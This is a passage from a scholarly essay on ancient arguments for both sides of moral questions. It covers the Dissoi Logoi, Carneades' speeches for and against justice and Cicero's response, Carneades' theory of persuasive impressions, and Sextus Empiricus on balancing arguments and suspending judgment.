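Wolfsdorf thinks this explanation is too charitable to the author. The author says that good and bad are the same, and if he had meant only that things are good for some people and bad for others, the replies about parents and beggars would miss the point. Wolfsdorf therefore supposes that the speaker for sameness moves from "good for doctors" to plain "good," and from "bad for the sick" to plain "bad." On this reading, the speakers disagree about whether anything is simply good without also being bad, and the replies are fair.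 But the step from "good for doctors" to "good" is a mistake, as Wolfsdorf acknowledges, and without it the examples don't support the conclusion. So either the speakers agree, or the speaker for sameness has no good argument. In either case, a listener who felt pulled both ways by this chapter would have no reason to suspend judgment.

Specifying "for whom" something is good or bad removes a contradiction, but people may still disagree. In the case of the grain merchant, everybody can agree that his silence is good for him and bad for the Rhodians. The two speakers disagreed about whether he *may* keep silent, and that question is complete without a "for whom."

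### True and false

Most of the apparent conflict in chapter 4 disappears in the same way. The speaker for sameness argues that a true statement and a false one can be the same statement. He imagines people sitting in a row who each say "I am an initiate," meaning a member of a mystery cult, though only one of them is telling the truth. He compares the statement to a man who is the same person in childhood and old age.

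The missing qualification is who is speaking. "I" refers to a different person each time, so the people in the row use the same words to make different claims. The speaker for difference comes close to saying this. On Wolfsdorf's interpretation, this speaker thinks a true statement consists of the words together with the event they describe, so the same words about different events make different statements. The speaker also asks whether his opponent's statement is true or false. If it is true, then by the opponent's account it is also false. This argument resembles the self-refutation argument against Protagoras.

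The chapter also uses the example of an accusation of temple robbery. The speaker for sameness points out that the accusation is true if the man did it and false if he didn't, and that courts judge the same statement to be both true and false. But a particular defendant either robbed the temple or did not, and no qualification will make both him and his accuser right. The speaker for difference remarks that jurors were not present at the events. They may therefore be unable to decide, like the jury in Antiphon's murder case, even though the question has a true answer.

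In chapter 5 the author comes close to stating the general point. His opponents say that the mad and the wise say the same things, except that the wise say them at the proper time. He answers that adding "when it is proper" changes the claim, so the two groups no longer say the same thing. Some people also claim that the same man exists and does not exist, since what exists here does not exist in Libya. He asks whether they mean "in some particular respect or in every respect." The same question would have quickly settled the debate about illness in chapter 1.

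### Seemly and shameful

Chapter 2 is about the Greek words *kalon* and *aischron*, which translators render as "seemly" and "shameful" or "fine" and "base." Wolfsdorf thinks that in this chapter they mean roughly what is socially appropriate and inappropriate.

Some of the examples meant to show that the seemly and the shameful are the same depend on circumstances. It is seemly for women to wash indoors but shameful for them to wash in a wrestling school, and shameful to run from the enemy but seemly to run from one's rivals in a race. The speaker himself explains the difference by timing. He quotes a poem in which the "Right Moment" makes the same things shameful and then seemly, and he concludes that everything is seemly at the right moment and shameful at the wrong one. This conclusion is too broad, since he doesn't say when it would be seemly to betray a friend. Still, nobody has to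 accept that running away is both seemly and shameful on the same occasion.

Other examples are foreign customs, many of them similar to those in Herodotus's *Histories*. Spartans approve of girls exercising naked, and Ionians are ashamed of it. Thracians tattoo their girls as an adornment, while other peoples tattoo wrongdoers as a punishment. The Massagetae, a people of Central Asia, eat their parents and consider burial inside one's children especially fine. Greeks would drive out anyone who did it.

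"Seemly among the Spartans" might mean only that Spartans approve. If so, Spartans and Ionians don't disagree, because an Ionian can accept that Spartans approve of things he dislikes. For some customs there may be nothing more to discuss. The author reports that Egyptians knead clay with their hands and dough with their feet, and apart from questions of hygiene, it would be odd to ask who is right.

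But a Greek who drives a man into exile for eating his parents thinks the man did something horrible, and is not just reporting a Greek custom. The Massagetae think such a man honors his parents. The two peoples may disagree less than it seems, because both may believe that children should honor their parents and differ only about how. If a Greek learned what the meal meant to the family and still thought it wrong, however, he would really disagree with them, and the words "among the Greeks" would only show which side he was on.

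The speaker for sameness makes a more ambitious argument by imagining that people everywhere bring whatever they consider shameful to a single pile, and then everyone takes from it whatever they consider seemly. He thinks nothing would remain. That is true only if, for every act somebody condemns, somebody else approves of it, and the customs of a handful of peoples can't establish this. Even if nothing did remain, that would show only that people's opinions differ.

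The speaker for difference replies that people who had brought gold would not take away brass, so people who brought shameful things could not take away seemly ones. He assumes that an act can be shameful whatever anyone thinks of it, just as a metal can be gold. His opponent denies this, so the two do disagree here. But the opponent offers a list of opinions, and the speaker for difference offers a comparison that assumes his conclusion, so a listener who found them equally convincing would have learned little about the question.

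### Just and unjust

In chapter 3, the speaker for sameness argues that the acts people call unjust are sometimes just. If your father or mother needs medicine and refuses it, it is just to hide it in their food and not tell them. If someone in your household is about to kill himself, it is just to steal his sword or rope, or to take it by force. So it is just to lie to your parents, steal from your friends and use violence on the people you love. If your father's enemies have overpowered him and put him in prison under sentence of death, it is just to break through the wall and get him out. A captive who has won his freedom by swearing to betray his city should break his oath. Greeks may use the treasures of Delphi and Olympia to pay for a war if only money can save them from imminent conquest by a foreign invader. The speaker even defends killing one's nearest relatives, because a god declared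 that Orestes and Alcmaeon, who each killed his mother, had acted justly.

The speaker who argues that just and unjust are different uses the method of chapter 1. If they were the same, he says, anyone who had done something just to his parents would also have done something unjust to them, and anyone who knew that a man was just would also know that he was unjust. The speaker never says whether the son should hide the medicine.

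The speaker for sameness claims that deceiving a parent, which is usually unjust, is just in the case of the hidden medicine. He doesn't claim that hiding it is just for the son and unjust for his mother, in the way that illness is good for doctors and bad for patients. On his account, some acts of deception are just and others are unjust, but no single act has to be both. The formal contradiction therefore disappears once a speaker specifies when deception is just, rather than for whom.

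Molinelli notes that these examples closely resemble a conversation in Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, a collection of stories about Socrates. A confident young man has classed lying and stealing as unjust, and Socrates shows that his rules are too simple by bringing up a sick child who won't take his medicine and a despairing friend who has a sword. Nobody in the conversation concludes that justice and injustice are the same, and the examples don't support that conclusion in the *Dissoi Logoi* either.

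But including "when" does not settle every case. Suppose a son and daughter are caring for their sick mother. They agree that the drug would save her life, that she understands this, and that she has refused it. The son wants to put it in her soup. The daughter says that their mother has decided and that they have no right to trick her. They disagree about the same act, toward the same person, on the same day, though they know the same facts. A utilitarian might side with the son, while a deontologist who believes in a strict duty not to deceive would side with the daughter. The speaker for sameness avoids this disagreement by not saying why the parent refuses, so listeners can imagine a stubborn patient who will be grateful later.

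The two sides of the prison case also balance only because the Dissoi Logoi leaves out what the father did. It describes him as overpowered by his enemies, which suggests that he did not deserve his sentence. An opponent could describe the prisoner as a murderer convicted by a fair court. A listener could consistently find both speeches convincing, because they would be about different men.

The rope is an easy case, since almost nobody thinks a man's right to his property matters more than stopping his suicide. The oath is fairly easy too. An opponent can say that the captive should never have sworn it, but keeping it would ruin fellow citizens who had agreed to nothing. The temple treasures are harder, because a Greek who believed that the gold at Delphi belonged to Apollo could grant that it would save Greece and still think it wrong to take it. The speaker defends Orestes, who killed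 his mother because she had killed his father, by citing a god's verdict, but in Aeschylus's play about the trial the votes are tied.

He also asks whether it is not "surely" just to enslave one's enemies, if one can capture an entire city and sell its people. He gives no argument for this, presumably because he expected no objection. Most readers now would regard it as a terrible crime, even against enemies. A Greek audience may have found this example as convincing as the one about the rope. How convincing an example seems depends partly on what its hearers already believe, which may be false.

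So the two speakers never argue with each other about particular cases, which is the disagreement that matters most in this chapter. One announces verdicts on the cases, and the other attacks the general claim that just and unjust are the same. The author didn't write a good speech on behalf of the mother, which a listener would need to hear to judge whether the son and daughter's dispute is evenly balanced.

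## Carneades' speeches for and against justice in Rome

In 155 BCE Carneades, the head of the skeptical Academy, traveled to Rome as an ambassador for Athens. He reportedly defended justice in a speech one day and refuted that speech the next. The speech against justice that ancient writers credit to him argues from particular cases. Cicero wrote a reply to it, so readers can check whether the reply answers those arguments.

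### The embassy

Around 158 BCE the Athenians plundered Oropus, a small town on their border. *Interpréter l'ambassade des trois philosophes en 155* (Terwagne, 2007) reconstructs what followed from scattered ancient reports. Oropus complained to the Roman Senate, which passed the case to the Greek city of Sicyon. The Athenians missed the hearing, and Sicyon fined them 500 talents, a ruinous sum for a city already in financial trouble. Athens appealed to Rome and sent the heads of three philosophical schools to plead its case. Carneades represented the Academy, Diogenes of Babylon the Stoics, and Critolaus the school Aristotle had founded. The Senate cut the fine to 100 talents, and according to the travel writer Pausanias, Athens never paid it.

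While they waited for the Senate, the philosophers lectured to large audiences. The historian Polybius, who heard them, described Critolaus as polished, Diogenes as restrained, and Carneades as violent and rapid. Cato the Elder was by then an old man and a famously strict defender of Roman tradition. Plutarch's life of Cato says he feared that young Romans would come to prefer a reputation for speaking to one for deeds in war. He urged the Senate to vote quickly, so that men who could so easily get whatever they wanted would go home and lecture to the sons of Greece. According to Pliny the Elder, Cato complained that it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades argued.

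Neither Plutarch nor Pliny mentions speeches about justice. Mas (2020), in *La embajada del 155 a. C*, finds only three writers who clearly place such a pair of speeches in Rome: Cicero, the rhetoric teacher Quintilian in the first century CE, and the Christian writer Lactantius in the early fourth. Mas also reports an observation from Powell's *The Embassy of the Three Philosophers to Rome in 155 BC* (2013) that some writers describe public performances and others mention speeches about justice, but none says that the speeches about justice were public.

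Cicero, the earliest of the three, wrote about a century after the embassy. He published his version of the speech against justice, and about six years later, in a letter of 45 BCE, he still had to ask his friend Atticus what business had brought the philosophers to Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) notes that scholars have doubted every part of the story, including whether Carneades gave the lectures. But historians agree that the embassy took place and that Carneades was part of it.

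### The speech against justice

The speech appears in the third book of Cicero's *On the Republic* (1928 translation), an imaginary conversation among Roman statesmen of the generation after the embassy. One of them, Lucius Furius Philus, reluctantly agrees to present Carneades' case against justice, which he calls a defense of wickedness. He says that people looking for gold don't mind getting covered in mud, so he shouldn't mind it when looking for justice. His friend Laelius reassures him that nobody will think he believes the arguments, because everyone knows he argues the other side as the easiest way of reaching the truth.

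Most of the surviving text comes from a reused manuscript that a scholar discovered in 1819. Lactantius quoted the speech in order to refute it, and his quotations fill some of the gaps. Hahm (1999) estimates in *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus* that no more than 40 percent of the speech survives.

According to Lactantius, the speech first presented Plato's and Aristotle's arguments for justice and then tried to refute them. The defenders of justice described it as the virtue that gives everyone their due and serves others rather than the person who has it. Philus replies that if justice were natural, it would be the same for everyone, as hot and cold are. But the Persians burned Greek temples because they thought it wicked to shut gods up inside walls, and many peoples have considered human sacrifice pious. Cretans find piracy honorable. Gauls think it disgraceful to grow grain by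 hand, so they arm themselves and reap other people's fields. The Romans forbid the peoples beyond the Alps to plant vines and olives, which makes Rome's vineyards and groves more valuable. Laws also change within a single city. The Voconian law had restricted what Roman women could inherit, so an old lawyer would now give different advice than he did in his youth. Philus asks which laws a good man is supposed to obey.

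Many of these examples resemble the foreign customs in the *Dissoi Logoi*, and like them show only that peoples disagree. Philus also damages his own case when he remarks that the Voconian law is "full of injustice to women." If justice were only what a city's laws establish, no law could be unjust, so his complaint requires a standard of justice that does not change with the law.

He does anticipate the reply that laws may vary while good men follow what is really just and give everyone their due. He asks what is then due to animals. Pythagoras and Empedocles, two revered early philosophers, held that justice protects every living thing, while the Stoics, as Mas notes, restricted it to gods and human beings. This is a better argument than the list of customs. Gauls and Romans may disagree only because one side is ignorant or greedy, but here learned people who agree that justice means giving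 everyone their due disagree about whom it covers.

Philus then contrasts justice with wisdom. In his sense of the word, it is wise to grow rich, extend one's borders and rule over as many others as possible, while justice requires people to spare everyone and leave others' property alone. Roman monuments praise generals for extending the empire, which they could do only by taking someone else's land. In Lactantius's summary, Romans who wanted to be just would have to give back everything they had taken and return to living in huts. Philus jokes that the Arcadians and Athenians must have feared an order to return their land, because they invented the story that their ancestors sprang from the soil like field mice.

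On this account, justice comes from weakness. People would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they would least like to keep wronging each other forever. Since nobody can be confident of getting away with it, they agree not to wrong each other. Plato had given much the same theory to Glaucon, a character in his own *Republic* who also says that he doesn't believe it. Philus borrows Glaucon's test as well. He compares a good man whom everyone takes for a criminal, and who ends up blind, exiled and destitute, with a wicked man whom everyone loves and honors, and asks who would hesitate over which of them to be.

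The private cases survive only through Lactantius. A man selling a house he knows to be unhealthy is honest but a fool if he tells the buyer, and wise but unjust if he keeps quiet. A buyer notices that a seller doesn't know what his goods are worth. A shipwrecked man comes across a weaker one clinging to a plank that will hold only one of them. A soldier running from a lost battle meets a wounded man on a horse. In the shipwreck, nobody else will ever know what the stronger man did, so he has no punishment to fear. Earlier in the speech, Philus brings up philosophers (probably the Epicureans) who say that wise people behave justly to avoid the anxiety of getting caught, and that reason doesn't apply here.

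The argument depends heavily on its use of "wise" and "foolish." The honest seller is poorer than he might have been, but few people would think his judgment was bad unless they already believed that good judgment means looking after oneself. The plank case is harder because the just man loses his life. It is particularly awkward for the Stoics, who held that nature attaches every creature to itself and its own survival, and who traced justice back to this attachment. If justice requires a man to drown, it seems to contradict the instinct it supposedly grew from. The Stoics therefore had to explain how concern for oneself can develop into a concern for others that is strong enough to die for.

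### Laelius' reply

Laelius replies with a theory of natural law. "True law is right reason in agreement with nature," he says, and it is the same in Rome and Athens, now and in the future. No senate can repeal it. Anyone who disobeys it runs away from himself and denies his human nature, and he suffers for this even if he escapes every ordinary punishment.

Any judgment of Laelius' reply has to be provisional. *Carneades' Role in Cicero's Conceptualisation of Justice* (Kotarcic, 2024) cites a count in which only 11 of 90 manuscript leaves survive, ten from Philus' speech and one from the end of Laelius'. The other surviving parts of Laelius' reply come from quotations in later authors.

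Laelius's theory does account for the variety of laws. If true law exists apart from the statutes of particular cities, differences among those statutes don't show that nothing is naturally just. But Philus had foreseen this answer and asked what natural justice requires, and in what survives, Laelius doesn't say how anyone could find out. A Persian and a Greek could both accept his description of true law and still disagree about temples.

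He offers two defenses of the empire. The first is that Rome gained its dominion by defending its allies. He holds that a war is just only if it avenges a wrong or repels an attack, and only after a declaration or a demand for reparation. This defense properly answers the charge of theft by denying it, but it is a historical claim that would have to hold for a great many wars. It also does not address the ban on foreign vineyards. The second defense is that nature gives the best the right to rule, to the benefit of the weak, as the mind rules the body. He concedes that slavery is unjust when the slaves are capable of governing themselves, though in practice the masters would decide who was capable.

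Laelius also warns that if Rome keeps breaking its treaties, only fear will keep its subjects obedient, and the state may not last. Mas points out that this argument defends justice as useful, which is close to what Philus had argued.

Laelius answers the private cases by denying that the prosperous wicked man is better off. He says a good man wants honor but doesn't insist on it, and can console himself with his own excellence if everyone treats him badly. People who already value being just will agree, but Philus was asking why anyone should value it even if it means drowning, and Laelius doesn't discuss that case in the text that survives.

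Cicero's *De finibus* credits Carneades himself with an example that better answers the seller's case. If you know that a poisonous snake is hiding where someone is about to sit down, and you would profit from his death, you act wickedly by saying nothing, although nobody could ever prove that you knew. As in the sale of the unhealthy house, a man keeps silent for profit and no one finds out. Yet hardly anyone would call the person who shouts a warning a fool. A listener who found Philus convincing about the house might well change his mind after hearing about the snake.

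Cicero arranged the debate so that Laelius would win. Carneades supposedly praised justice and then attacked it, but in Cicero's version Philus attacks it first and Laelius then defends it. Kotarcic accepts the common explanation that people remember the last speech better, and adds that Cicero was following the order of a Roman trial, in which the prosecution spoke before the defense. Philus' apologies also help Laelius, as does the company's delight when Laelius finishes. Mas still thinks that Philus defends the bad position well and Laelius defends the good one badly. Kotarcic judges Laelius more favorably, and thinks he moves the discussion from what motivates people to what justice is. Readers who prefer Laelius' speech can't easily tell how much of its effect comes from his reasons and how much from his speaking last.

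### How much of the speech is Carneades'

Philus says that he is repeating Carneades, but he can't be doing so throughout. His last surviving example concerns a peace treaty with Numantia, a town in Spain, which he had to deal with as consul in 136 BCE, nineteen years after the embassy. When Rome rejected the treaty, Mancinus, the general who had made it, supported a bill to hand him over to the Numantines. Pompeius, who had made a similar treaty, fought to save himself. Philus says that Mancinus was the more honorable man and Pompeius the more prudent.

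Jean-Louis Ferrary, a French historian of Rome, argued that Cicero took his material from a treatise by Clitomachus, a pupil of Carneades, rather than from a record of speeches in Rome. Hahm finds Ferrary's case against Philus' claim convincing. Ferrary also doubted that Carneades had criticized the Roman empire. Mas thinks that some Romans of Cicero's day saw their foreign policy as plunder but is less sure that anyone did in 155. Powell goes further and treats the speech as a fiction that Cicero modeled on Plato's *Republic* and adapted to his own dialogue. Kotarcic shares this view in *Cicero Carneadeus* (2024).

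The evidence for the private cases is the most indirect, since Lactantius paraphrased a speech that Cicero had written for Philus, who was supposed to be reporting Carneades. The "plank of Carneades", which law students still discuss, rests on this evidence. Lactantius also wanted to show that only Christians could answer such puzzles. Hahm suspects that Lactantius picked out excerpts and rearranged them, and agrees with Ferrary that scholars shouldn't use them as an outline of the speech. *De finibus* gives some independent support, because there Cicero, in his own voice, credits Carneades with the snake example, which is about undetected wrongdoing.

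The general attack on natural justice, with its cases of secret injustice, most plausibly goes back to Carneades, who spent much of his career arguing against the Stoics. Cicero probably added the Roman history. Nothing survives of the speech for justice. Quintilian says that Carneades attacked justice with no less force than he had defended it the day before, but Quintilian was writing more than two centuries later, and no ancient writer describes how an audience compared the two speeches. The story is therefore poor evidence that anyone found them equally persuasive.

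### What Carneades may have wanted

Lactantius suggests in one work that Carneades was showing off, speaking as an orator performing an exercise, without the firm opinions a philosopher ought to have. Carneades was a gifted speaker who may well have enjoyed an audience, and the performance would have advertised his school. But he could have shown off on any subject, and as Mas remarks, it is hard to see how a speech against justice would have helped Athens. The city wanted leniency for robbing its neighbor, and the argument that all states are robbers would have done little for its case.

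In a shorter work, Lactantius gives a more generous explanation, that Carneades was attacking philosophers' accounts of justice and not justice itself. This fits the Academy's ordinary practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Academics usually let others defend a theory and argued against it from premises that its supporters accepted or would find hard to reject. On this reading, Carneades could have been devoted to justice and still have thought that Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics had failed to explain its basis. Quintilian says that Carneades was not an unjust man.

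Carneades may instead have wanted his audience to suspend judgment. Some ancient reports give this as the purpose of Academic argument, but the details of the story fit this explanation badly. To produce suspension, the two speeches should balance each other, but Carneades reportedly used the second to refute the first. An audience that accepted the refutation would be left with an objection to justice and no defense of it. Mas adds that an ambassador could hardly tell the Senate not to decide because there were good arguments for and against reducing the fine.

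If Carneades was testing the philosophers' arguments for justice, his audience had no reason to stop believing in justice, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### Persuasive impressions

Carneades' account of how to act without certainty came out of his dispute with the Stoics. They held that some impressions are so clear, and arise in such good conditions, that they could not have come from anything false. A wise person accepts only those and so never has a mere opinion. The Academics answered that a false impression can be exactly like a true one, as when someone mistakes a man for his identical twin, however good the light. If so, a wise person who refuses mere opinions has to suspend judgment about everything. The Stoics objected that such a person could not act or even inquire.

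Carneades replied that people can follow persuasive (*pithanon*) impressions. The Greek word also applied to persuasive speech. Cicero translated it as *probabile*, meaning something that invites approval, so modern writers call the theory "probabilism," although it does not involve calculating odds.

Sextus Empiricus gives the fullest account of how the testing works. An impression is persuasive when it clearly appears true, which rules out a glimpse from far away or in the dark. Carneades admitted that some persuasive impressions are false, but he thought that most are true and that people reasonably act on what is usually true.

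An impression is more credible if it conflicts with nothing else the person perceives or believes. Sextus illustrates this with Menelaus, who in one Greek legend sailed from Troy with a phantom of his wife Helen, thinking it was her. When he met the real Helen in Egypt, he saw her clearly but could not believe it was her, because he thought he had left Helen on his ship. An impression is more credible still if the person has also examined the circumstances one by one, such as the light, the distance, the state of their own eyes and the time they had to look.

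In Sextus's best-known example, a man enters a dark room, sees a coil of rope, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. When he turns back, he notices that it isn't moving and begins to think it isn't a snake. But snakes go stiff in winter, so he prods the coil with a stick. When it still doesn't move, he accepts that it is a rope.

How much testing is needed depends on the stakes and the time available. People ask one witness about a small matter, but in a serious one they check each witness against the others. A man who is running from enemies and suspects an ambush in a ditch should go another way without stopping to look. Testing can never rule out error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory an early form of fallibilism, the view that people can reasonably rely on beliefs that might turn out to be false.

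Under this theory, a listener can test a persuasive speech instead of simply trusting or ignoring it, and does not need to be certain about justice to do so. A speech that sounds convincing on first hearing is like the coil at first sight, and the sensible response is to look again. Philus' claim that the honest seller is a fool loses much of its appeal when compared with the case of the snake under the seat. His claim that justice is only convention conflicts with his own complaint about the Voconian law.

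Such tests are weaker in ethics, however. The man in the dark room can prod with his stick and expect a live snake to react. Nobody can prod the case of the plank, so a listener can only compare his impression of it with his impressions of other cases and with his other beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the comparison will mislead him, as Menelaus's false belief about the ship did. A Roman who had grown up owning slaves could have found Laelius's argument about natural rulers persuasive and consistent with his other beliefs.

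The claim that most persuasive impressions are true also needs support. Later experience supports it for ropes and snakes, because people who mistake one for the other usually find out. But someone can misjudge a question of justice and may never learn of the mistake, so nobody knows how often persuasive moral impressions are true.

### Did Carneades have views of his own?

Carneades' pupils could not agree about what he believed. He wrote nothing, and he defended two accounts of how the wise person lives. In the first, the wise person never assents to anything but acts on persuasive impressions without taking them to be true. In the second, the wise person does assent and so holds opinions, while remembering that they may be wrong. His pupil Clitomachus thought the first was Carneades' real position. Metrodorus, another pupil, and later Philo of Larissa, the last head of the school, preferred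 the second. Kotarcic reports that Cicero trusted Clitomachus and thought Carneades had defended holding opinions only for the sake of argument. Yet according to Cicero, Clitomachus said he could never work out what Carneades himself approved.

A joke from the embassy shows how easily people confused Carneades' arguments with his beliefs. While the ambassadors were waiting on the Capitol, Albinus, the Roman magistrate who was to present them to the Senate, teased Carneades for thinking that he was not a real magistrate and that Rome was not a real city. The Stoics taught that only the wise truly hold office. Carneades pointed to Diogenes and said it was this Stoic who thought so. Albinus had probably heard Carneades draw out the consequences of Stoic theory and mistaken them for Carneades' own opinions.

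In ethics, Carneades sometimes argued for positions that nobody held. Cicero describes Carneades' classification of every possible view about the goal of life, which Kotarcic sets out in a table. Carneades took three things people might naturally want, namely pleasure, freedom from pain, and natural advantages such as health. The goal could be to pursue one of these, to obtain it, or to combine it with moral goodness, which gives nine views. Two had no defenders. Carneades himself argued that the goal was to obtain the natural advantages, and Cicero says he did this to attack the Stoics, not because he believed it.

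Both speeches in a pair may be wrong, so trying to list every possible answer makes it less likely that a good one will be missed. But the list is only as complete as its assumptions allow, and it leaves out the view that life has no single goal.

### Arguing both sides to get nearer the truth

Cicero, an Academic himself, argued both sides in most of his philosophical works. He says in the *Academica*, his dialogue on knowledge, that the purpose is to draw out something true or as near to the truth as possible. Aristotle had recommended the exercise for a similar reason. Cicero adds Carneades' idea that a person can choose a side without claiming to know that it is right. Sextus later objected that someone who finds one side more convincing has stopped being a skeptic.

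At the end of *On the Nature of the Gods*, after a Stoic has defended the gods' care for the world and an Academic has attacked his arguments, Cicero says that the Stoic's case seemed to him nearer to a likeness of the truth. Cicero belonged to the Academic's school, so his judgment shows that its members did not always side with their own speaker.

The method works only if each side gets its best case and the judge is willing to hear objections, and Cicero didn't always meet this standard on justice. In the *Laws*, written soon after *On the Republic*, he again bases justice on nature, then asks the Academy of Arcesilaus and Carneades to keep quiet because it would do too much damage to an argument he thinks he has put together rather neatly. Kotarcic defends him by arguing that he had already tested the rival positions and approved the one that survived, as Carneades would have done. But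 the objections he wanted to keep out were the ones Laelius had left unanswered, including the question of how anyone discovers what natural law requires.

Cicero handled the private cases better when he returned to them a few years later in *On Duties*. For the case of the plank, he reports the opinion of Hecato, a Stoic from Rhodes, that a wise man will not pull a plank away from a fool, because that would be unjust. If two wise men reach it together, one will give it up to the man whose life is worth more to himself or his country, or they will leave it to chance if they are equal in this. Hecato rejects Philus' assumption that wisdom means saving oneself, and he distinguishes taking another man's plank from giving up one's own.

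Cicero also gives the general argument missing from what survives of Laelius' speech. He says that enriching oneself by harming another person is more contrary to nature than poverty or death, because it would destroy human society, just as a body would die if each limb tried to take the others' strength. Like Philus' attack, this argument starts from nature. It explains why people in general must not live by robbing one another, but it explains less well why a drowning man whom nobody can see should spare the other man on the plank, since society will survive either way.

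In the same book, Cicero discusses a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and does not tell the Rhodians that more grain ships are on the way. Cicero has Diogenes of Babylon, Carneades' fellow ambassador, defend the merchant's silence, and Diogenes' pupil Antipater argue against it. Diogenes distinguishes concealing something from merely not mentioning it. Antipater replies that people have a duty to look after one another's interests. After presenting both arguments at some length, Cicero concludes that the merchant should have told the Rhodians about the other ships.

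## Sextus Empiricus and suspending judgment when arguments balance

After presenting both sides of the merchant's case, Cicero decided for the Rhodians. Sextus Empiricus, who wrote about two and a half centuries later, argued both sides of many questions and decided none of them. He thought that people who find opposed arguments equally convincing will suspend judgment, and that peace of mind will follow.

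### From opposed arguments to tranquillity

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus defines skepticism as the ability to set appearances and thoughts against each other so that they have equal force. This leads first to suspension of judgment and then to tranquillity.

Sextus opposes one appearance to another when he notes that the same tower looks round from far away and square from close up. He also opposes one thought to another. If someone argues from the order of the heavens that the gods look after the world, the skeptic can reply that good people often fare badly and bad people well. Finally, he opposes thoughts to appearances. Snow looks white, but the early philosopher Anaxagoras argued that snow is frozen water and water is black, so snow is black. The opposed claims have to conflict, but one need not be the denial of the other. For example, the Stoics thought god was a breath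 that runs through everything, and Epicurus thought gods had human form, but both views could be false.

Conflicting accounts have equal force, or equipollence (*isostheneia*), when none is more convincing than the others. Sextus describes suspension of judgment (*epochē*) as mental rest, and tranquillity (*ataraxia*) as an untroubled condition of the soul.

Sextus says that skepticism began with talented people who were disturbed by the contradictions in things and hoped to calm themselves by finding out what was true. But the opposed claims seemed equally strong, so they suspended judgment, and found that they were calm anyway. Sextus says that tranquillity follows suspension "even as a shadow follows its substance." He compares these people to the painter Apelles, who tried to paint the foam on a horse's mouth and did it so badly that he gave up and threw his sponge at the picture. The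 sponge left a mark that looked just like foam.

The story of Apelles fits the first skeptics better than their pupils, who know how it ends and so throw the sponge on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gisela Striker, a historian of ancient philosophy, takes Sextus to mean that people can reach this kind of tranquillity only if they do not try for it. If so, Sextus makes tranquillity harder for his readers to reach by telling them that it is the skeptic's aim.

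Sextus thinks suspending judgment is calming because it frees people from beliefs that things are good or bad by nature. People who think something is good by nature feel tormented while they lack it. Once they have it, they become wildly elated and then dread losing it. People without such beliefs neither pursue nor avoid things eagerly. They still get cold and thirsty, but Sextus thinks they suffer less than people who also believe these feelings are bad by nature. In a part of Book 3 that Harland (2022) renders in modern English in *Mediterranean peoples*, Sextus adds that bystanders sometimes faint at an operation the patient can bear, because they think it is horrible.

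This has some merit, but it does not cover everything Sextus promises. Richard Bett, a translator of Sextus, points out in *How Ethical Can an Ancient Skeptic Be?* (2012) that Sextus attributes tranquillity to suspending judgment on all topics but explains only how beliefs about good and bad disturb people. The question of whether snow is really white, for example, does not keep people awake. Some beliefs about value are also calming. A Stoic who thinks that virtue is the only good, and that nobody can take it away, has little to fear. Sextus says he would silence such people by pointing out that philosophers disagree about this, but their disagreement shows at most that the Stoic may be wrong, not that he is anxious.

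Myles Burnyeat, another modern scholar, also objected that a skeptic can be at peace with an unanswered question only if satisfied that no answer is coming, but Sextus insists that the skeptic is still looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the work of Michael Frede, suggests in reply that after many failed inquiries a skeptic may have come to expect no answer, without accepting any theory that answers are impossible. That would be enough for calm, though someone who expects no answer may not look very hard for one.

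### "To every argument an equal argument is opposed"

Skeptics used this phrase as a kind of motto. It sounds like a doctrine about all arguments, and a skeptic who believed it would be a dogmatist, Sextus's word for anyone who claims to have discovered how things really are.

Sextus explains each part of the skeptics' phrase "to every argument an equal argument is opposed." "Every argument" means every argument he has examined that tries to establish something non-evident, meaning something that neither the senses nor plain thought makes obvious. "Equal" means equally convincing or unconvincing. The words "as it appears to me" are implied throughout, so someone who says the phrase is reporting a state of mind. Sextus compares the skeptics' phrases to purgative drugs, which drive harmful fluids out of the body and then leave along with them.

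On this reading, Sextus claims much less than Protagoras, who, according to Seneca, said a speaker can argue either side of any question with equal success. That claim would be false if good speakers always lost when arguing one side of even a single question. If Sextus met an argument he could not balance, his earlier reports would still be true, and he would only have to stop saying the phrase.

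Sextus is equally careful to separate himself from the Academic skeptics. He charges them with dogmatically denying that anyone can find the truth. That charge may be unfair, but he also draws a distinction that does not depend on it. He argues that even if Plato accepted the superiority of the virtuous life only as more probable than not, Plato was not a skeptic, because he still preferred one view to another. For Sextus, anyone who finds one impression more credible than another on even a single non-evident matter is a dogmatist.

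This rules out Carneades' persuasive impressions as a guide to such matters, as well as Cicero's verdict on the merchant. It also makes Sextus's own position fragile. An Academic who finds Antipater's speech slightly better than Diogenes' can say so, go on listening, and perhaps change his mind, but a Pyrrhonian who notices the same slight preference has to find more to say for Diogenes.

### What is good by nature

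Sextus's ethical arguments concern whether anything is good or bad *by nature*, that is, really good or bad and not just apparently so. Machuca, in *Moderate Ethical Realism in Sextus’ Against the Ethicists?*, finds three disputes in these passages. Philosophers disagree about how to define the good, about which things are good, and, once Sextus has added his own arguments, about whether anything is. His main argument appears in Book 3 of the *Outlines* and at greater length in *Against the Ethicists*. Fire is warming by nature and warms everyone, and snow is chilling by nature and chills everyone. He applies the same standard to goodness:

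- If anything is good by nature, it is good for everyone.
- Nothing is good for everyone.
- Therefore nothing is good by nature.

A parallel argument shows that nothing is bad by nature.

To support the second premise, Sextus first attacks the things philosophers had proposed as naturally good. The Epicureans argued that pleasure is naturally worth choosing because newborn animals seek it. Sextus replies that a drunkard's pleasure leads to poverty and sickness, while painful toil leads to knowledge and wealth. If the boldness of lions shows that courage is naturally good, he argues, then the timidity of deer and hares shows that cowardice is natural too. As for wealth, if a tyrant were about to attack the rich and leave the poor alone, everybody would rather be poor.

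He then turns to customs, as the *Dissoi Logoi* does, but his collection is much larger. The law he lives under requires children to care for their fathers, while the Scythians, he says, cut their fathers' throats once they are past sixty. Solon let Athenians kill their own children, but later laws forbade it. A Roman who gives up his inheritance escapes his father's debts, but a Rhodian has to pay them anyway. The Cilicians honored men who died as bandits. Worshippers sacrifice pigs to Heracles but never to Sarapis. When the ruler of Sicily offered two philosophers at his court long flowered robes of the Persian kind, Plato refused to wear women's clothing, but Aristippus put his on.

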